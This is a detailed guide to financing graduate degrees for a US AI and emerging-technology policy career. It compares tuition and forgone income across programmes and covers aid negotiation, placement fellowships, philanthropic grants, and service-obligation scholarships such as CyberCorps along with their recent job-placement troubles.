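# Paying for graduate school on the way to an emerging-technology policy career

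## What the degrees cost and when they are worth paying for

Emerging-technology policy covers the laws, budgets, export controls and safety rules that governments apply to technologies such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Most jobs in US federal policy are in Washington, DC, at executive agencies, congressional offices and committees, and think tanks, which are research organisations that try to inform or influence policy. Many people in these jobs hold a graduate degree, which often costs $100,000 or more. Students pay for it with grants, loans, or money that obliges them to work for a funder or employer.

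### The three degrees

The usual choice is a policy master's, a professional degree in public policy, public administration, international affairs or security studies. It normally takes two academic years with a summer internship between them, and most students pay tuition, minus any discount the school gives. The exact title (MPP, MPA, MIA) matters little to employers, according to *US policy master's degrees*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers with social impact.

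A law degree (JD) takes three full-time years and usually costs the most. It suits people who want to work as government lawyers, shape policy through legal advocacy, or have a well-paid fallback outside policy. A PhD takes five or six years, but most American programmes waive tuition and pay a stipend. It makes sense for someone who may want an academic career or a post that requires a doctorate, such as a senior job in science funding. American PhDs begin with a year or two of courses equivalent to a master's, so 80,000 Hours advises people planning a PhD not to take a master's first.

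Most of the advice aimed at this career comes from the 80,000 Hours guide and emergingtechpolicy.org. The 80,000 Hours guide's latest American prices are for 2023–24. Emergingtechpolicy.org is the careers site of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technologists in government. Horizon also publishes the site's articles as a podcast, *Policy Career Guides*. The relevant episodes are "Why go to graduate school if you want to work in policy?", "Policy master's: Cost and funding" and "How to fund law school?". My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Policy Career Guides* lists their last updates as falling between November 2023 and May 2024.

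80,000 Hours says its evidence comes from the experience of people who have worked in Washington for several years, background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. This is good evidence about how hiring works and which programmes hold evening classes, but weak evidence about whether the degree is worth getting, because nobody followed a group of graduates and compared them with similar people who skipped the degree. Horizon's agreement with 80,000 Hours adds less support than it seems to, because the two probably draw on the same source. Horizon's cost guide has nearly the same headings in the same order as the 80,000 Hours section on funding, which 80,000 Hours adapted from an earlier guide.

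### Prices

A school's sticker price is its published tuition. The net price is what remains after subtracting grants and scholarships, but not loans, and it is the figure to compare between offers. Forgone income is the pay a student gives up by working less, or not at all, while studying.

80,000 Hours lists these sticker prices. The American ones are for 2023–24, so they show how programmes compare but not what a student will pay now.

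| Programme | Length | Tuition per year | Total tuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins SAIS, MA International Relations | 2 years | $59,950 | $119,900 |
| Harvard Kennedy School, Master in Public Policy | 2 years | $57,660 | $115,320 |
| Georgetown, MA Security Studies | 2 years | about $44,150 | about $88,300 |
| George Washington, MA Security Policy Studies | 2 years | $39,900 | $79,800 |
| George Mason, MS Biodefense (from outside Virginia) | 2 years | about $31,050 | about $62,100 |
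| George Mason, MS Biodefense (Virginia residents) | 2 years | about $16,375 | about $32,750 |
| Oxford, Master of Public Policy | 1 year | about $60,300 | about $60,300 |
| Cambridge, MPhil Technology Policy | 1 year | about $43,000 | about $43,000 |
| King's College London, MA War Studies | 1 year | about $38,200 | about $38,200 |

Someone who applies this winter will start in autumn 2027, and the American prices given here are from four academic years earlier. If tuition rose by 4% a year (an illustrative assumption), Harvard's $57,660 would become about $67,500. Each school's tuition page has the actual figure. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Know Before You Go* (2026) puts the typical cost of a self-funded master's at $20,000 to more than $80,000 a year. The most expensive law schools are near the top of that range, at almost $70,000 a year in Horizon's November 2023 guide, or about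 $210,000 over three years, before rent.

Many universities charge by the credit, so two degrees from the same school can differ substantially in price. Georgetown's Security Studies degree requires 36 credits, while its Master of Public Policy requires 48. In the 80,000 Hours figures, the policy degree cost about $113,000, roughly $25,000 more than Security Studies. Taking fewer courses also leaves more time for a job.

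### What two years really cost

Suppose a student leaves a $60,000 job for Georgetown's Security Studies degree and gets no aid. The Council of Graduate Schools assumes that salary for a new public-policy graduate, so it may be high for someone who doesn't yet have the degree. Living costs of $35,000 a year are also an assumption, and include $3,000 to $4,000 for the health insurance that many schools require. The half-time job pays half the salary. The calculation excludes taxes and raises.

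| Over two years | No job | Half-time job in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition (2023–24 price) | $88,300 | $88,300 |
| Living costs | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Pay earned while studying | $0 | $60,000 |
| Cash the student must find | $158,300 | $98,300 |
| Foregone income | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Tuition plus foregone income | $208,300 | $148,300 |

Adding tuition, living costs and foregone income gives $278,300 without a job and $218,300 with one. Those totals overstate the price of the degree, because the student would pay rent anyway. The fourth row shows how much money the student needs. The last row shows how much worse off the student is after the degree than after two more years at work.

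The half-time job is worth $60,000, about two-thirds of the tuition, and few scholarships are that large. The chance to work while studying is the best argument for the Washington schools. Georgetown teaches Security Studies only in the evening, and 80,000 Hours estimates that more than 80% of its students work or intern alongside the degree, often full-time. A student who keeps a full-time job gives up no pay, so the only remaining cost is tuition. At Harvard most students work part-time, but very few manage a full-time job. Foreign students have fewer options, since they can work only on campus for their first two semesters.

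Forgone income also changes the comparison with a "free" PhD. The Council of Graduate Schools describes an applicant, Brian, who must choose between a five-year PhD with a tuition waiver and a $25,000 annual stipend, and a two-year master's at $52,000 a year with no aid. It warns that the three extra years of study could cost him $180,000 in pay, but that figure leaves out the stipend. Over five years, he would receive $125,000 from the PhD. With the master's, he would spend $104,000 and then earn $180,000 over three years of work, for a net $76,000. On these numbers the PhD leaves him $49,000 ahead after five years, though with the master's he would by then have three years of experience and perhaps a promotion. A starting salary above about $76,000, rather than the $60,000 assumed here, would put the master's ahead.

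### Studying abroad

A one-year British degree reduces tuition and means one less year of lost pay. Cambridge costs $43,000, and giving up the same $60,000 salary for a year brings the total to $103,000, less than Georgetown with a half-time job. Continental Europe can be cheaper still. 80,000 Hours gives about $42,500 for two years at Sciences Po in Paris and about $3,200 for two years at ETH Zurich, which offers a master's in science, technology and policy. The online table *UK / EU Policy Master's Options* lists two dozen programmes as a starting point.

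Foreign degrees cost less but give less access to Washington, and 80,000 Hours does not generally recommend them for careers in US policy. It cites, among other evidence, a 2018 survey that asked American international-relations scholars for the five best master's programmes for a policy career. Georgetown was on 61% of lists, compared with 18% for the London School of Economics, the only foreign school in the top ten. 80,000 Hours itself points out that professors' views are a poor proxy for employers' views, and the loss of internships during term probably matters more than the ranking. A foreign degree looks best for someone who already has Washington experience and needs only the credential. The fully funded master's programmes in Beijing carry a separate risk, since time in China can delay or block a security clearance.

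### Fellowships that are jobs

"Fellowship" has two meanings in this field, and applicants who confuse them can budget for money they won't receive. A university or foundation fellowship is an award that pays for study. A placement fellowship is a temporary paid job in government or a think tank, and it doesn't cover tuition.

The Horizon Fellowship places current students and recent graduates in paid work in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It requires no policy experience, according to Rutgers University, but fellows need the right to work in the United States and must live in the Washington area during the placement. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a grants directory entry, lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, with $15,000 towards health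 care. Those sums are worth confirming with Horizon. Applications for the 2027 round closed on 30 August 2026, and the previous round also closed at the end of August. TechCongress runs a similar scheme that places people with technical backgrounds in Congress.

For someone who can get one, a fellowship placement may provide much of what a master's would: a Washington network, a first policy job and a recognisable name on a CV. A junior fellow also earns $75,000 a year, while a Georgetown student pays $44,150. However, 80,000 Hours considers fellowships better complements to a master's than substitutes for one. Fellows' outcomes are consistent with both views. According to a Horizon advert that Rise reposted, every past fellow went on to a policy or public-service job or a graduate programme, so some took the degree anyway. Horizon also selects its fellows competitively, and many of them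 might have found policy work without the fellowship.

Horizon's Career Accelerator is a virtual programme that runs from September to May and offers mentoring and help with applications, including those to graduate school. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) mentions career development funding of up to $100,000 per participant. Anyone hoping to spend it on tuition should first ask Horizon what it covers.

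### The case for paying

The argument for paying for the degree holds only if people with graduate degrees have an advantage in getting senior policy jobs, the degree itself causes that advantage, and the advantage lasts long enough to repay the cost.

The first has decent support. Federal agencies rank most jobs on a scale from GS-1 to GS-15. A bachelor's degree qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's or JD for GS-9, although experience can often substitute. In personnel data that 80,000 Hours analysed, 13.3% of employees at GS-9 had a master's as their highest degree and 0.5% had a PhD. At GS-15, the shares were 31.7% and 14.2%. So a graduate degree helps, but 42.5% of people at GS-15 had only an undergraduate degree, nearly as many as had a master's or PhD. PhDs are much more common at older think tanks. In one sample, 53% of scholars at think tanks founded before 1960 had PhDs, compared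 with 13% at those founded after 1980.

Credentials matter least in Congress, though they matter more on committees than in members' personal offices. A person who wants to write AI legislation for a senator therefore has a much weaker reason to pay for a degree than one who hopes to run a programme at the Department of Defense. But people move between these institutions, and someone without a graduate degree may be unable to make later moves. The case for a degree as a route into federal jobs has weakened since the guides appeared. The government cut hiring in 2025 and ended the Presidential Management Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours had given as an example of what a top master's could lead to.

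The second premise is shakier, because people who get into good graduate schools tend to be able, well connected and well funded already, and they might have risen without the degree. 80,000 Hours concedes this in a footnote but doesn't correct for it in its salary or staffing figures. Some of the effect must be real, because the GS-9 rule is formal and some Washington internships take only graduate students. Nobody in this literature has measured how much of the rest is due to selection.

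That uncertainty matters a great deal to the third premise. 80,000 Hours reports that congressional staff with a master's earn about $15,000 a year more than colleagues with only a bachelor's degree. If the degree causes the whole gap, a student who doesn't work during the course recovers the $208,300 in about fourteen years, and one who works half-time recovers $148,300 in about ten, before tax and interest. If selection explains half of the gap, those times double to about twenty-eight and twenty years. In *Policy school can be a really good deal*, Anschell suggests treating the degree as a two-year investment in a forty-year career, and reports that alumni who graduated at least ten years earlier found it had led to more opportunities than they expected. These are the impressions of people who chose to go, and Anschell had not yet attended policy school when collecting them.

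A person who wants influence over AI policy may accept a poor financial return on a degree. Even so, a low net price and a job during term make more financial sense than the most prestigious school at any price, particularly as the details of a person's education seem to matter less as a career advances.

### Waiting, or going without

Both guides advise most new graduates to work for one to three years first. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, one of Horizon's guides, gives this advice while noting that most policy professionals eventually get a graduate degree. The advice is sound because a year in a congressional office costs nothing and may show that policy work is a bad fit before someone spends $88,300. That year also strengthens applications for admission and aid. The average policy master's student is about 26 and has two or three years of experience. Employers also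 care less about an unrelated first job after someone has been to graduate school, so the degree is more useful after a false start than before one.

A harder objection, from people worried about AI, is that two or three years may be too long to spend in school if the technology advances quickly. 80,000 Hours accepts that urgency counts against any graduate degree, especially a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject, but thinks it rarely rules out a master's for someone who otherwise wants to work in AI policy. Its guide attaches no dates to that judgement, and the guide's application advice is for students starting in 2024.

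Whether a degree is worthwhile now depends on timing. A student who applies this winter will finish a two-year master's in 2029, a JD in 2030 and a PhD in 2032 or 2033. Someone who expects the most important government decisions about AI to come before 2030 would have perhaps a year after the master's to influence them, in a junior post. That person would probably do better to take a job or placement fellowship now, and full-time study far from Washington is hard to justify. Someone who expects the decisions to continue through the 2030s would spend a much smaller share of the important years studying, and would have time to reach the senior posts where the credential is most useful.

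Evening study in Washington makes the choice easier, because the student can work on policy throughout. The objection also applies only if the applicant has policy work to give up. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who have applied for a few dozen policy jobs without any sign of interest from employers should consider graduate school, and for them even a short timeline is a weak reason not to enroll.

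## Scholarships, funded programmes and grants that need not be repaid

The best funding for graduate school never has to be repaid and doesn't require the student to take a particular job after graduation. It includes need-based aid, which depends on the student's finances, and merit aid, which is a tuition discount for a strong application. Named scholarships have their own criteria and often a separate application form. An assistantship pays the student to help a professor with teaching or research. Outside grants come from foundations and other private funders.

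One aid letter may combine several of these awards. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) considers both merit and financial need. So does Harvard Kennedy School, according to Grantable's *Robert C. Seamans, Jr. Fellowship in Science, Technology, and Public Policy Grant*. Schools also include loans in the same letter, which makes an offer look more generous than it is, so 80,000 Hours advises reading each offer closely before accepting. Aid deadlines can fall earlier than admission deadlines.

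### Two master's programmes that charge no tuition

Princeton and Yale waive tuition for every student on their main policy master's. For students on its two-year Master in Public Affairs (MPA), Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs also covers fees and health insurance and pays a living stipend (Princeton SPIA, 2025). Foreign students get the same terms as Americans, and nobody has to apply separately or take a campus job. Princeton tops up outside awards to its own rate, so a small outside scholarship may not increase a student's total funding.

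Anschell puts the Princeton stipend at $35,000 a year, plus $850 a week for students who spend the summer in an unpaid internship. That would cover the living costs assumed earlier, so a student could finish without borrowing. Sergio Rodriguez Camarena, a 2024 graduate who appears in Princeton SPIA's *What It Means to Graduate Debt-Free* (2026), turned down funding from other policy schools because he wanted to spend his time meeting alumni and professors instead of working as a teaching or research assistant.

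Yale's two-year Master in Public Policy (MPP) is a little less generous. Yale and outside scholarships cover full tuition for students, according to the Yale Jackson School of Global Affairs' *Admissions Requirements*. Anschell says students also receive stipends of up to $27,000 a year, but the school's *graduate admissions viewbook*, from about 2024, says only about half of each class gets a living stipend. The other half would need around $70,000 for two years of living costs. Yale also offers up to $6,000 for the summer, and foreign students can take its paid teaching and research jobs.

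Both programmes are small, with about 70 places a year on Princeton's MPA and 35 at Yale. Anschell estimates from class sizes that Harvard's MPP gets three times as many applications as Princeton's MPA and seven times as many as Yale's, assuming the three schools accept similar shares of applicants. If this is roughly right, many people who apply to Harvard are skipping two schools that would charge them nothing. Neither school charged an application fee when Anschell applied. 80,000 Hours reports that about a quarter of successful applicants to Princeton's MPA had a grade average below 3.6, so imperfect grades don't rule applicants out. Yale typically accepts applications from August to December, so the deadline for starting in autumn 2027 is likely to be in December 2026.

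### Awards that students compete for

Georgetown's Tech and Public Policy Scholars programme is the closest match to this career. It supports students interested in online platforms, AI agents or technology regulation, and it is open to foreign and part-time students. *Scholars Program*, by Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, gives the award both as up to $35,000 for each of two years and as up to $35,000 across both. The full award would cover about 62% of the $113,000 that Georgetown's MPP cost in 2023–24 under the first version and about 31% under the second, so applicants should ask the school which is right.

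Scholars also work 10 to 20 hours a week for a Georgetown professor at $23 an hour, or between $8,000 and $16,000 over 35 weeks. Five students hold the award this year. Applications for 2027–28 open in February 2027, and only students on McCourt School degrees can apply. That excludes the evening degree in Security Studies, which belongs to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service.

80,000 Hours lists several larger awards, though its terms date from about 2023–24:

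- Georgetown's School of Foreign Service covers full tuition for its Donald F. McHenry Global Public Service Fellows.
- Johns Hopkins SAIS does the same for its Public Service Fellows on the MA in International Relations.
- Stanford's Knight-Hennessy Scholars receive up to three years of tuition for a graduate degree and a stipend, worth more than $150,000 in total.
- The Marshall Scholarship pays full tuition for Americans at any British university, and the Rhodes Scholarship does so at Oxford.

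The first two have "public service" in their names, so an applicant should ask whether they come with any obligation after graduation.

Since 80,000 Hours called Columbia "very stingy", Columbia SIPA (2025) has announced a scholarship that pays up to 65% of tuition for US citizens and permanent residents, starting with students entering in autumn 2026. Applicants need three years of prior service and a grade average of at least 3.4, according to Columbia SIPA's *Public Service Scholarship*, and the school considers their commitment to return to service. At the 2023–24 price of $131,100, the maximum award would still leave about $46,000 to pay. Georgetown's Security Studies degree would need a discount of almost half to cost less than that.

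Law students have more to gain from merit aid because their degree costs more. Many law schools offer merit scholarships to their strongest applicants, according to Grinnell College's *Paying for Grad School*. New York University's Furman Public Policy Scholarship, described in NYU Law's *Regulation & Public Policy*, pays full tuition for all three years of the JD and is designed for people who want policy careers. NYU's other full-tuition awards, Root-Tilden-Kern and ASPIRE, are for students who commit to public service or government work. The school also guarantees summer funding to first- and second-year students who take public-interest or government positions.

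### How generous is Harvard?

80,000 Hours, citing anecdotal evidence, names Harvard Kennedy School among the more generous top schools. But a dean told Anschell that only eight of the roughly 500 people admitted to the MPP each year received full funding. When asked whether the school could match a full-tuition offer from elsewhere, she laughed and said "just go to the other school".

Both accounts could be accurate, because a school can give many students partial awards and very few full ones. Harvard's full awards also go largely to students in a different degree. According to Opportunities for Youth's *Funding Your Masters Education at Harvard Kennedy School* (2025), its American Service Fellowship pays full tuition and a stipend for at least 50 public servants and veterans, but only in the mid-career Master in Public Administration. An account of the whole school would therefore include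 far more money than an MPP applicant can get.

For the MPP, Anschell's figure is the better guide because it is specific and apparently comes from an official who had no reason to make the school look stingy. It implies a 1.6% chance of full funding. It does not cover the typical partial award, which matters more to most applicants, so they should ask Harvard what share of MPP students receive grants and how large the median grant is.

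### Funded PhDs, and leaving early

Many American PhD students teach classes or work on a professor's research in return for free tuition and a stipend. At Princeton, though, fellowships are the main source of support in the humanities and social sciences, according to ResearchTweet's *Fully Funded PhD in Public Affairs at Princeton University*. Some universities admit PhD students without any funding, as the admissions consultancy Accepted notes. An unfunded offer removes the main financial reason for choosing a PhD over a master's.

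The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offers the five-year Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship to students who want to research the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. At American, British and Canadian universities, it pays tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, with another $10,000 for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The deadline for the round described there was 21 November 2025.

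80,000 Hours advises against enrolling in a PhD with the plan of leaving with a free master's, though this is possible in principle because the course phase usually earns the student one. The applicant would have to mislead the department about wanting a doctorate and take a place and several years of funding meant for a future researcher. The plan may also fail, since departments are less likely to admit someone they suspect of it, and professors are less willing to supervise them. Even if it works, the student spends two years learning research methods, whereas a policy master's would have taught them to write memos and introduced them to people in government.

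Someone who starts a PhD in good faith and then changes their mind isn't being dishonest. Someone seriously considering a doctorate can reasonably count the option to leave with a master's in its favour. For people who want only a master's, Princeton and Yale offer one free, in a more useful subject and without the need for deception.

### Grants for AI policy careers

A few philanthropic funders pay for study because they want more people working on AI risk. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its career development and transition funding supports people in any country and at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks. Graduate study is eligible, according to Granted AI's *Career Development and Transition Funding*, a third-party listing with a notice that it may be out of date.

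Open Philanthropy's record suggests that it pays tuition. It once recommended about $4.9 million over two years for early-career people, and called the total an estimate partly because future tuition costs were uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records that in an earlier round for AI policy careers, the funder offered money to some applicants who did not yet know whether a graduate school would admit them. So it makes sense to apply for a grant and a degree at the same time. 80,000 Hours says the bar for these scholarships is high but many people underestimate their chances.

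EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund, which 80,000 Hours also recommends and which occasionally paid for graduate degrees. It is launching a Transformative AI Fund and promises fast, early-stage grants for technical AI safety and AI governance. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* has a career-funding track for people working on the danger that AI lets a small group seize power. Applicants to either should ask whether a degree qualifies before planning around a grant.

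Horizon awards Career Accelerator funding at its discretion. The uses listed by fundsforNGOs include unpaid or badly paid policy jobs, professional courses, conferences, travel and relocation, but not degree tuition, although Horizon can approve other uses. The money may therefore help a student more with an unpaid Washington internship than with a degree. Horizon usually expects participants to have the right to work in the United States, but may consider exceptional foreign applicants for routes such as graduate study.

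Many other private awards are for particular groups. The American Association of University Women, for example, has a fellowship for women who are not US citizens or permanent residents. George Washington University's *External Opportunities for International Affairs & Public Policy Fellowships* is useful for finding more, but several of the awards it lists require government service afterwards. It also includes a fellowship for the foreign service of USAID, the aid agency that the government closed in 2025.

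### Applying, and asking for more

Merit aid tends to go to the strongest candidates, so seeking it starts with the application. Anschell spent about 40 hours applying to four schools, not counting study for the GRE, the standard graduate admissions test. Essays took 25 of those hours, and someone starting from scratch might need 60 hours in total. Anschell's essays named alumni whose careers were models for Anschell's own plan, and deans at several schools said they found this persuasive. 80,000 Hours generally recommends taking the GRE even where it is optional, since a high score can lead to more aid.

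Applying to several schools also helps with bargaining. Most schools have some flexibility over aid, and 80,000 Hours says that they won't withdraw an offer because someone politely asks for more. It suggests roughly this procedure:

1. Collect admission letters and aid offers, ideally from schools of similar rank.
2. Write to the preferred school, thank it for the offer, and attach the others.
3. Explain what makes the alternatives attractive, such as price, location or particular professors.
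4. Name a price at which the preferred school would be the first choice. The lowest price from a similar school is a reasonable request.
5. Mention financial need if it is real, and ask to speak to the admissions director.
6. If another school raises its offer in the meantime, go back and ask again.

80,000 Hours describes two students who did this at Georgetown's Security Studies programme. One, who had no aid at first, sent Georgetown admission letters from Oxford and Berkeley, which would have cost about $20,000 less and had staff in relevant fields. The student also sent aid offers from Tufts, George Mason and Johns Hopkins. Even with that aid, those schools were more expensive than Georgetown, but the offers showed that other schools wanted the student. After a call with the admissions director and meetings on campus, Georgetown took 12.5% off tuition, or about $9,200. That implies total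 tuition of about $73,600, so the case must predate the $88,300 price.

The other student began with a 25% discount and raised it to 40% by sending letters from Johns Hopkins, Columbia, George Washington and several European programmes. At the 2023–24 price, the extra 15 percentage points would be worth about $13,200.

80,000 Hours knows of at least six such successes, all at this programme and all gains of 12.5% to 15%. Nobody counted the students who asked and got nothing, so it's unclear how often Georgetown agrees. Results elsewhere vary widely. Anschell's friend got another school to match Howard University's offer of full tuition and $35,000 a year, while Harvard's dean dismissed the idea of matching. Still, asking takes only a few emails and a call, and even a one-in-five chance of 12.5% off Georgetown's tuition would be worth about $2,200 on average.

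### Funding against location

Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's policy school, would generally go wherever the funding is best. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he argues that Harvard, Chicago, Columbia and SAIS differ little in quality, and that "even the Harvard brand is not worth $50-100k in debt". 80,000 Hours gives more weight to studying in Washington, where students can work in policy during term and meet people who hire.

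Part of the disagreement is about money, because a job during term also provides funding. The table uses the same salary and prices as before, and the last column again compares each student with someone who stays in their job for two years.

| Offer | Tuition | Pay given up | Stipend | Worse off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton MPA | $0 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Yale MPP, with the top stipend | $0 | $120,000 | $54,000 | $66,000 |
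| Georgetown Security Studies, no aid, full-time job | $88,300 | $0 | $0 | $88,300 |
| Georgetown Security Studies, 40% aid, half-time job | $52,980 | $60,000 | $0 | $112,980 |
| Yale MPP, no living stipend | $0 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Georgetown Security Studies, no aid, half-time job | $88,300 | $60,000 | $0 | $148,300 |

Princeton works out better financially than Georgetown, even for a student who would work full-time while studying at Georgetown. Free tuition at Yale without a stipend is worth slightly less than a 40% discount at Georgetown combined with a half-time job, though a paid teaching post at Yale could reverse that. In general, a school where the student can't work has to be about $60,000 cheaper to match one where they can work half-time.

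Studying in Washington doesn't guarantee that saving. SAIS is in the city, but 80,000 Hours groups it with Harvard and Yale as a school where very few students work full-time. Blattman's advice therefore works well for the four schools he compares, but less well when the alternative is an evening programme such as Georgetown's and the student really will work.

The value of the network is harder to estimate, and it depends on the person. Someone who has spent two years in a congressional office has many of the contacts that a Washington school would provide, and should usually take the cheaper offer. A newcomer has a better reason to pay extra for Washington. Blattman thinks that an elite school helps people with little experience more than those with a long CV. But debt can prevent graduates from taking the jobs that a network helps them find. Stefanie Mavronis, another graduate in Princeton's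 article, doubts that she could have accepted her first job, with a Baltimore city councilman, if she had owed money.

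## Scholarships and employer funding that require work in return

Some funders pay for a degree if the student promises to work afterwards for them or for an employer they approve. This promise is called a service obligation. Its main terms are which employers count, how long the student must work, when the work must start, and what the student owes if they don't do it.

CyberCorps Scholarship for Service is a typical example. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and participating universities choose the scholars. The scholarship covers tuition and fees, and graduate students get a stipend of $37,000 a year. Binghamton University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* lists up to $6,000 a year more for items such as books, a laptop and conferences. NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS)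 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) gives these terms:

- Employers: the graduate must do cybersecurity work for a federal agency, Congress, a state, local or tribal government, or certain nonprofits, or teach the subject at a participating university. The programme aims to place at least 70% of scholars in the federal executive branch.
- Length: the work must last at least as long as the scholarship did.
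- Start: the job must begin within 18 months of graduation, and the graduate must complete the service within five years.
- Default: the graduate must repay the award. Any unpaid amount becomes a federal loan, with interest counted from the date of the award.

Someone who leaves before completing a year of service owes the whole award, according to Augusta University's *service agreement 2025*.

### The main awards

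The CyberCorps terms here are current. The other figures come from earlier rounds, so applicants should check them with each programme.

| Award | What it pays | Work owed | Degrees funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps | Tuition, fees and $37,000 a year | Same length as the award | Degrees focused on cybersecurity or the security of AI |
| SMART (Defense Department) | Tuition and about $30,000 to $46,000 a year | One year per year funded | Technical fields only |
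| CIA graduate scholarship | Up to about $18,000 a year | About 1.5 times the length of the award | Fields the agency needs |
| Pickering and Rangel fellowships | Up to about $42,000 a year for two years | Five years as a diplomat | Master's degrees, including public policy and international affairs |
| Truman Scholarship | Up to $30,000 in total | Three of the seven years after the degree | Most degrees that lead to public service, including policy and law |

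Seven University of Central Florida students won SMART scholarships this year. The awards come with full tuition, summer internships and a civilian job at the Defense Department (Huston, 2026, *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships*). SMART won't pay for a policy master's or a law degree, but it could suit a computer scientist who is happy to reach policy through a technical job. Applications usually close in early December, so the round for autumn 2027 has probably just ended.

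The Pickering and Rangel fellowships fit a policy master's best, but only for people who want to be diplomats. The five years in the Foreign Service will include postings abroad and mostly involve work unrelated to technology. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people in July 2025. Anyone interested in these fellowships or the CIA scholarship should first confirm that the programme is choosing students for 2027.

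The Truman Scholarship has the least restrictive obligation, because many kinds of public and nonprofit work count. However, students apply in their third year of college and need their college's nomination, so anyone who has already graduated cannot apply.

### Is the trade worth making?

A service award is a good deal if the graduate would want the job anyway, the job will exist, and the graduate could afford to leave early. CyberCorps is a good test of all three conditions because its terms are generous and its recent history is well documented.

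At Georgetown's 2023–24 price for Security Studies, two years of CyberCorps would cover $88,300 in tuition and pay $74,000 in stipends, for a total of $162,300. That is slightly more than the $158,300 in cash that a student without a job would need for the same degree. NSF reports an average salary of $87,539 for scholars who finished a master's between 2020 and 2025.

The work is mostly technical. The National Security Agency has hired 846 graduates, more than any other employer. Some scholars go into policy, and NSF's list of their job titles includes "Cyber Policy Analyst" and "Homeland Security Legislative Aide". One alumnus with a master's in public policy from George Washington University became critical infrastructure policy director at a federal bank regulator. But a job on AI export controls probably wouldn't count toward the work requirement, and neither would most think tank jobs.

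The obligation also comes on top of the time spent on the degree. A student who finishes in 2029 and owes two years of service can't freely change jobs until 2031, which is a serious drawback for someone in a hurry to work on AI policy.

### When the jobs disappeared

Until 2025, scholars had little reason to doubt they would find a job. Then the Trump administration froze hiring and cut staff. From February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled scholars' job offers, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. The programme also cancelled its annual job fair. In July, OPM told scholars to "get creative" in their job search and reminded them that jobs with government contractors don't count.

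NSF's January 2026 report nevertheless gives a placement rate of 95.3%. This figure covers everyone who has graduated since the programme began, except 410 graduates who were still looking for a job within the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%. Many of the 410 may yet find qualifying work, so 88% probably understates the final rate. But most of the people in either figure graduated before the hiring cuts, so neither is a good guide to the chances of someone graduating in 2029. The share of 2025 and 2026 graduates with a qualifying job would be far more useful to applicants, who can ask their university for it.

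In November 2025, OPM said that once that autumn's government shutdown ended, it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. It also said that it had not sent any scholars to repayment. The shutdown ended that month, but five months later CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* still described the deferment as a plan, so graduates can't count on an automatic extension. OPM said at the time that it was confident of placing nearly all eligible scholars within a couple of months.

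Internships, which scholars must also complete, were no more reliable. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised 100 paid places for summer 2026, then cancelled them because its parent department had no funding. In an email quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a CISA official apologised to scholars for giving them the run-around for a second year. Congress later funded the agency, but CISA didn't answer when CyberScoop asked whether the internships would go ahead.

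The programme continues under the name CyberAICorps, and NSF announced the first awards to universities under that name in July 2026. New scholars must learn either to use AI in cybersecurity or to protect AI systems. This could make the scholarship more useful to people interested in AI, but it worried existing scholars. An official email quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* warned that students enrolling now would not be employable in two or three years "without significant AI background". The email also temporarily relaxed the targets for where scholars work, although an OPM spokesperson told CyberScoop that placement requirements had not changed. Scholars are still responsible for finding their own jobs, according to NSF's *FAQ*.

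Georgetown University is leaving the CyberCorps programme, which it used to fund students in Security Studies and law. That made it one of the best options for people interested in policy. Georgetown expects its last cohort to graduate in spring 2028, so it can't fund anyone who starts a two-year degree in autumn 2027. It is leaving because NSF now provides too little money for the faculty who run the scheme, not because its graduates can't find work. Students who want CyberCorps funding for a policy degree will have to find another participating university that accepts such degrees.

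### What it costs to leave

A scholar who received $162,300 and found no qualifying job would owe about $200,000 by the end of the 18-month search, assuming the university paid half at the start of each year and the debt accrued interest at an illustrative rate of 8%.

The government rarely cancels these debts. Between 2018 and 2025, it fully released seven people from their obligation and partly released eleven. But default has been uncommon. Of the 6,146 people who had received the scholarship by October 2025, 293 were in repayment, including 123 who never graduated.

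How much this risk matters depends on what the student would have done otherwise. Someone who would have borrowed $160,000 for the same degree loses little by trying, because the worst outcome is roughly the debt they would have had anyway. The scholarship is much riskier for someone who could have kept a job and studied in the evening, gone to Princeton for free, or skipped graduate school. This kind of award least suits people like the scholars who told CyberScoop, in *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, that they had never considered government work and joined only to pay for their education.

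SMART reduces one of these risks by matching each scholar with a Defense Department facility at the start. A match doesn't guarantee a job, but it is better than searching for one during a hiring freeze. Applicants for any service award should find out before signing whether the obligation lapses if the government withdraws the job.

### Tuition assistance from an employer

With tuition assistance, an employer pays part or all of an employee's tuition. This is usually safer than a service scholarship because the student already has the job and knows whether they like it. It also works well with evening degrees.

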